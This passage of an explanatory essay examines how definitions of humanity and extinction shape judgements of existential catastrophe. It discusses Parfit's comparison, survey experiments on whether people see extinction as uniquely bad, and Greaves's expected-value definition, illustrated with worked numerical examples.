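The definition of humanity affects s. Someone who thinks only human beings can give the future this value sets s at zero, even if machines are certain to replace us, while someone who shares Bostrom's broader view might set it high. People who think extinction is bad only because of how it happens set F at zero, so for them the second war is worse than the first only because it kills another 80 million people.

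We should therefore be suspicious if someone uses Parfit's comparison to argue that human extinction is far worse than any catastrophe with survivors. They have replaced "a war that leaves nobody and nothing of comparable value" with "human extinction", and "80 million people who can recover" with "survivors". Parfit's reasoning doesn't cover universal uploading, which might preserve most of F, or Last Man Standing, where the survivors can't recover.

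In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on how people judge a similar comparison. The 2,507 participants were members of the general public in the United States and Britain, and British students. They compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants found extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one.

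In the basic version, only about 23 percent did. The share was about 44 percent when the victims were zebras, and about 47 percent when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The share rose to about half when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about 77 percent when humanity would otherwise have a future far better than the present.

The researchers concluded that people tend to focus much more on the immediate deaths and suffering than on the future that extinction would prevent. The sterilization result supports this, because that version greatly reduces D but leaves the loss of the future unchanged. But some people who gave the other answer in the basic version may have considered the future and doubted that civilization would recover after losing 80 percent of its people, in which case their answer could be correct. None of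 these versions varied whether anything would take our place, so they don't show how many people would still find extinction uniquely bad if successors followed.

### Whether loss of value can replace extinction

If the future's value explains why extinction matters, perhaps we could stop asking when humanity is extinct and instead ask how much value an event destroys. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't mention extinction.

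Greaves rejects the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, partly because our species is certain to die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. Only premature extinction could be a catastrophe in a sense that matters to our decisions. She also reads "humanity" as Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, so a mere change of species doesn't count as the end of humanity.

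"Potential" is hard to define. If it means the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, but we would surely want to call the takeover a catastrophe. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

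To calculate the fraction of value lost, we need to know what would count as losing everything. Greaves uses immediate but painless human extinction. If V is the expected value before the event, W is the expected value after it, X is the expected value given such an extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large, then the event is a catastrophe when V − W is greater than α(V − X). Her definition covers disasters that leave everyone alive, but it still uses extinction to measure how much is lost.

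The choice of definition can change whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose V is 100 and a permanent dictatorship would reduce it to 40, a loss of 60. Suppose also that extinction means the end of all intelligent, sentient life from Earth, and X is 0. The value at stake is then 100, and the dictatorship destroys 60 percent of it. If extinction means only the end of *Homo sapiens*, and machines would probably continue and do fairly well, X might be 60. The value at stake is then 40, and the loss is 150 percent of that. With α at 90 percent, the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on the narrow definition but not on the wide one that Greaves uses.

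She deliberately leaves α vague and says that 50 or 90 percent would be reasonable. At 50 percent, the dictatorship would meet both definitions. Her reading of "humanity" also doesn't specify how intelligent or sentient life must be, so Torres's surviving chimpanzees remain a difficult case. She notes that even a takeover by non-sentient machines need not be a catastrophe if the machines later created many beings with good lives. In that case, humanity as she reads the term could be extinct for a time even though most of the future's value was still to come.

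Greaves would use whatever probabilities the evaluator's evidence supports, but she can't define a catastrophe as an event that makes the evaluator more pessimistic. Extinction would leave no evaluator to become pessimistic. The definition would also date some catastrophes too late. If a dictatorship secretly made itself permanent and people discovered this years later, their expectations would collapse when they found out, but the catastrophe would have happened when the dictatorship took over. Greaves therefore asks how an event would change the future, not what we would learn from it.

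Her definition also assumes that premature extinction would be very bad, as she acknowledges. Suppose someone thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness, and puts V at −50 and X at 0. With α at 90 percent, the right-hand side of the formula is −45. An event that changes nothing involves a loss of 0, which is greater than −45, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe under the formula, while immediate extinction, with a "loss" of −50, does not. People with this view would need a different benchmark, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.
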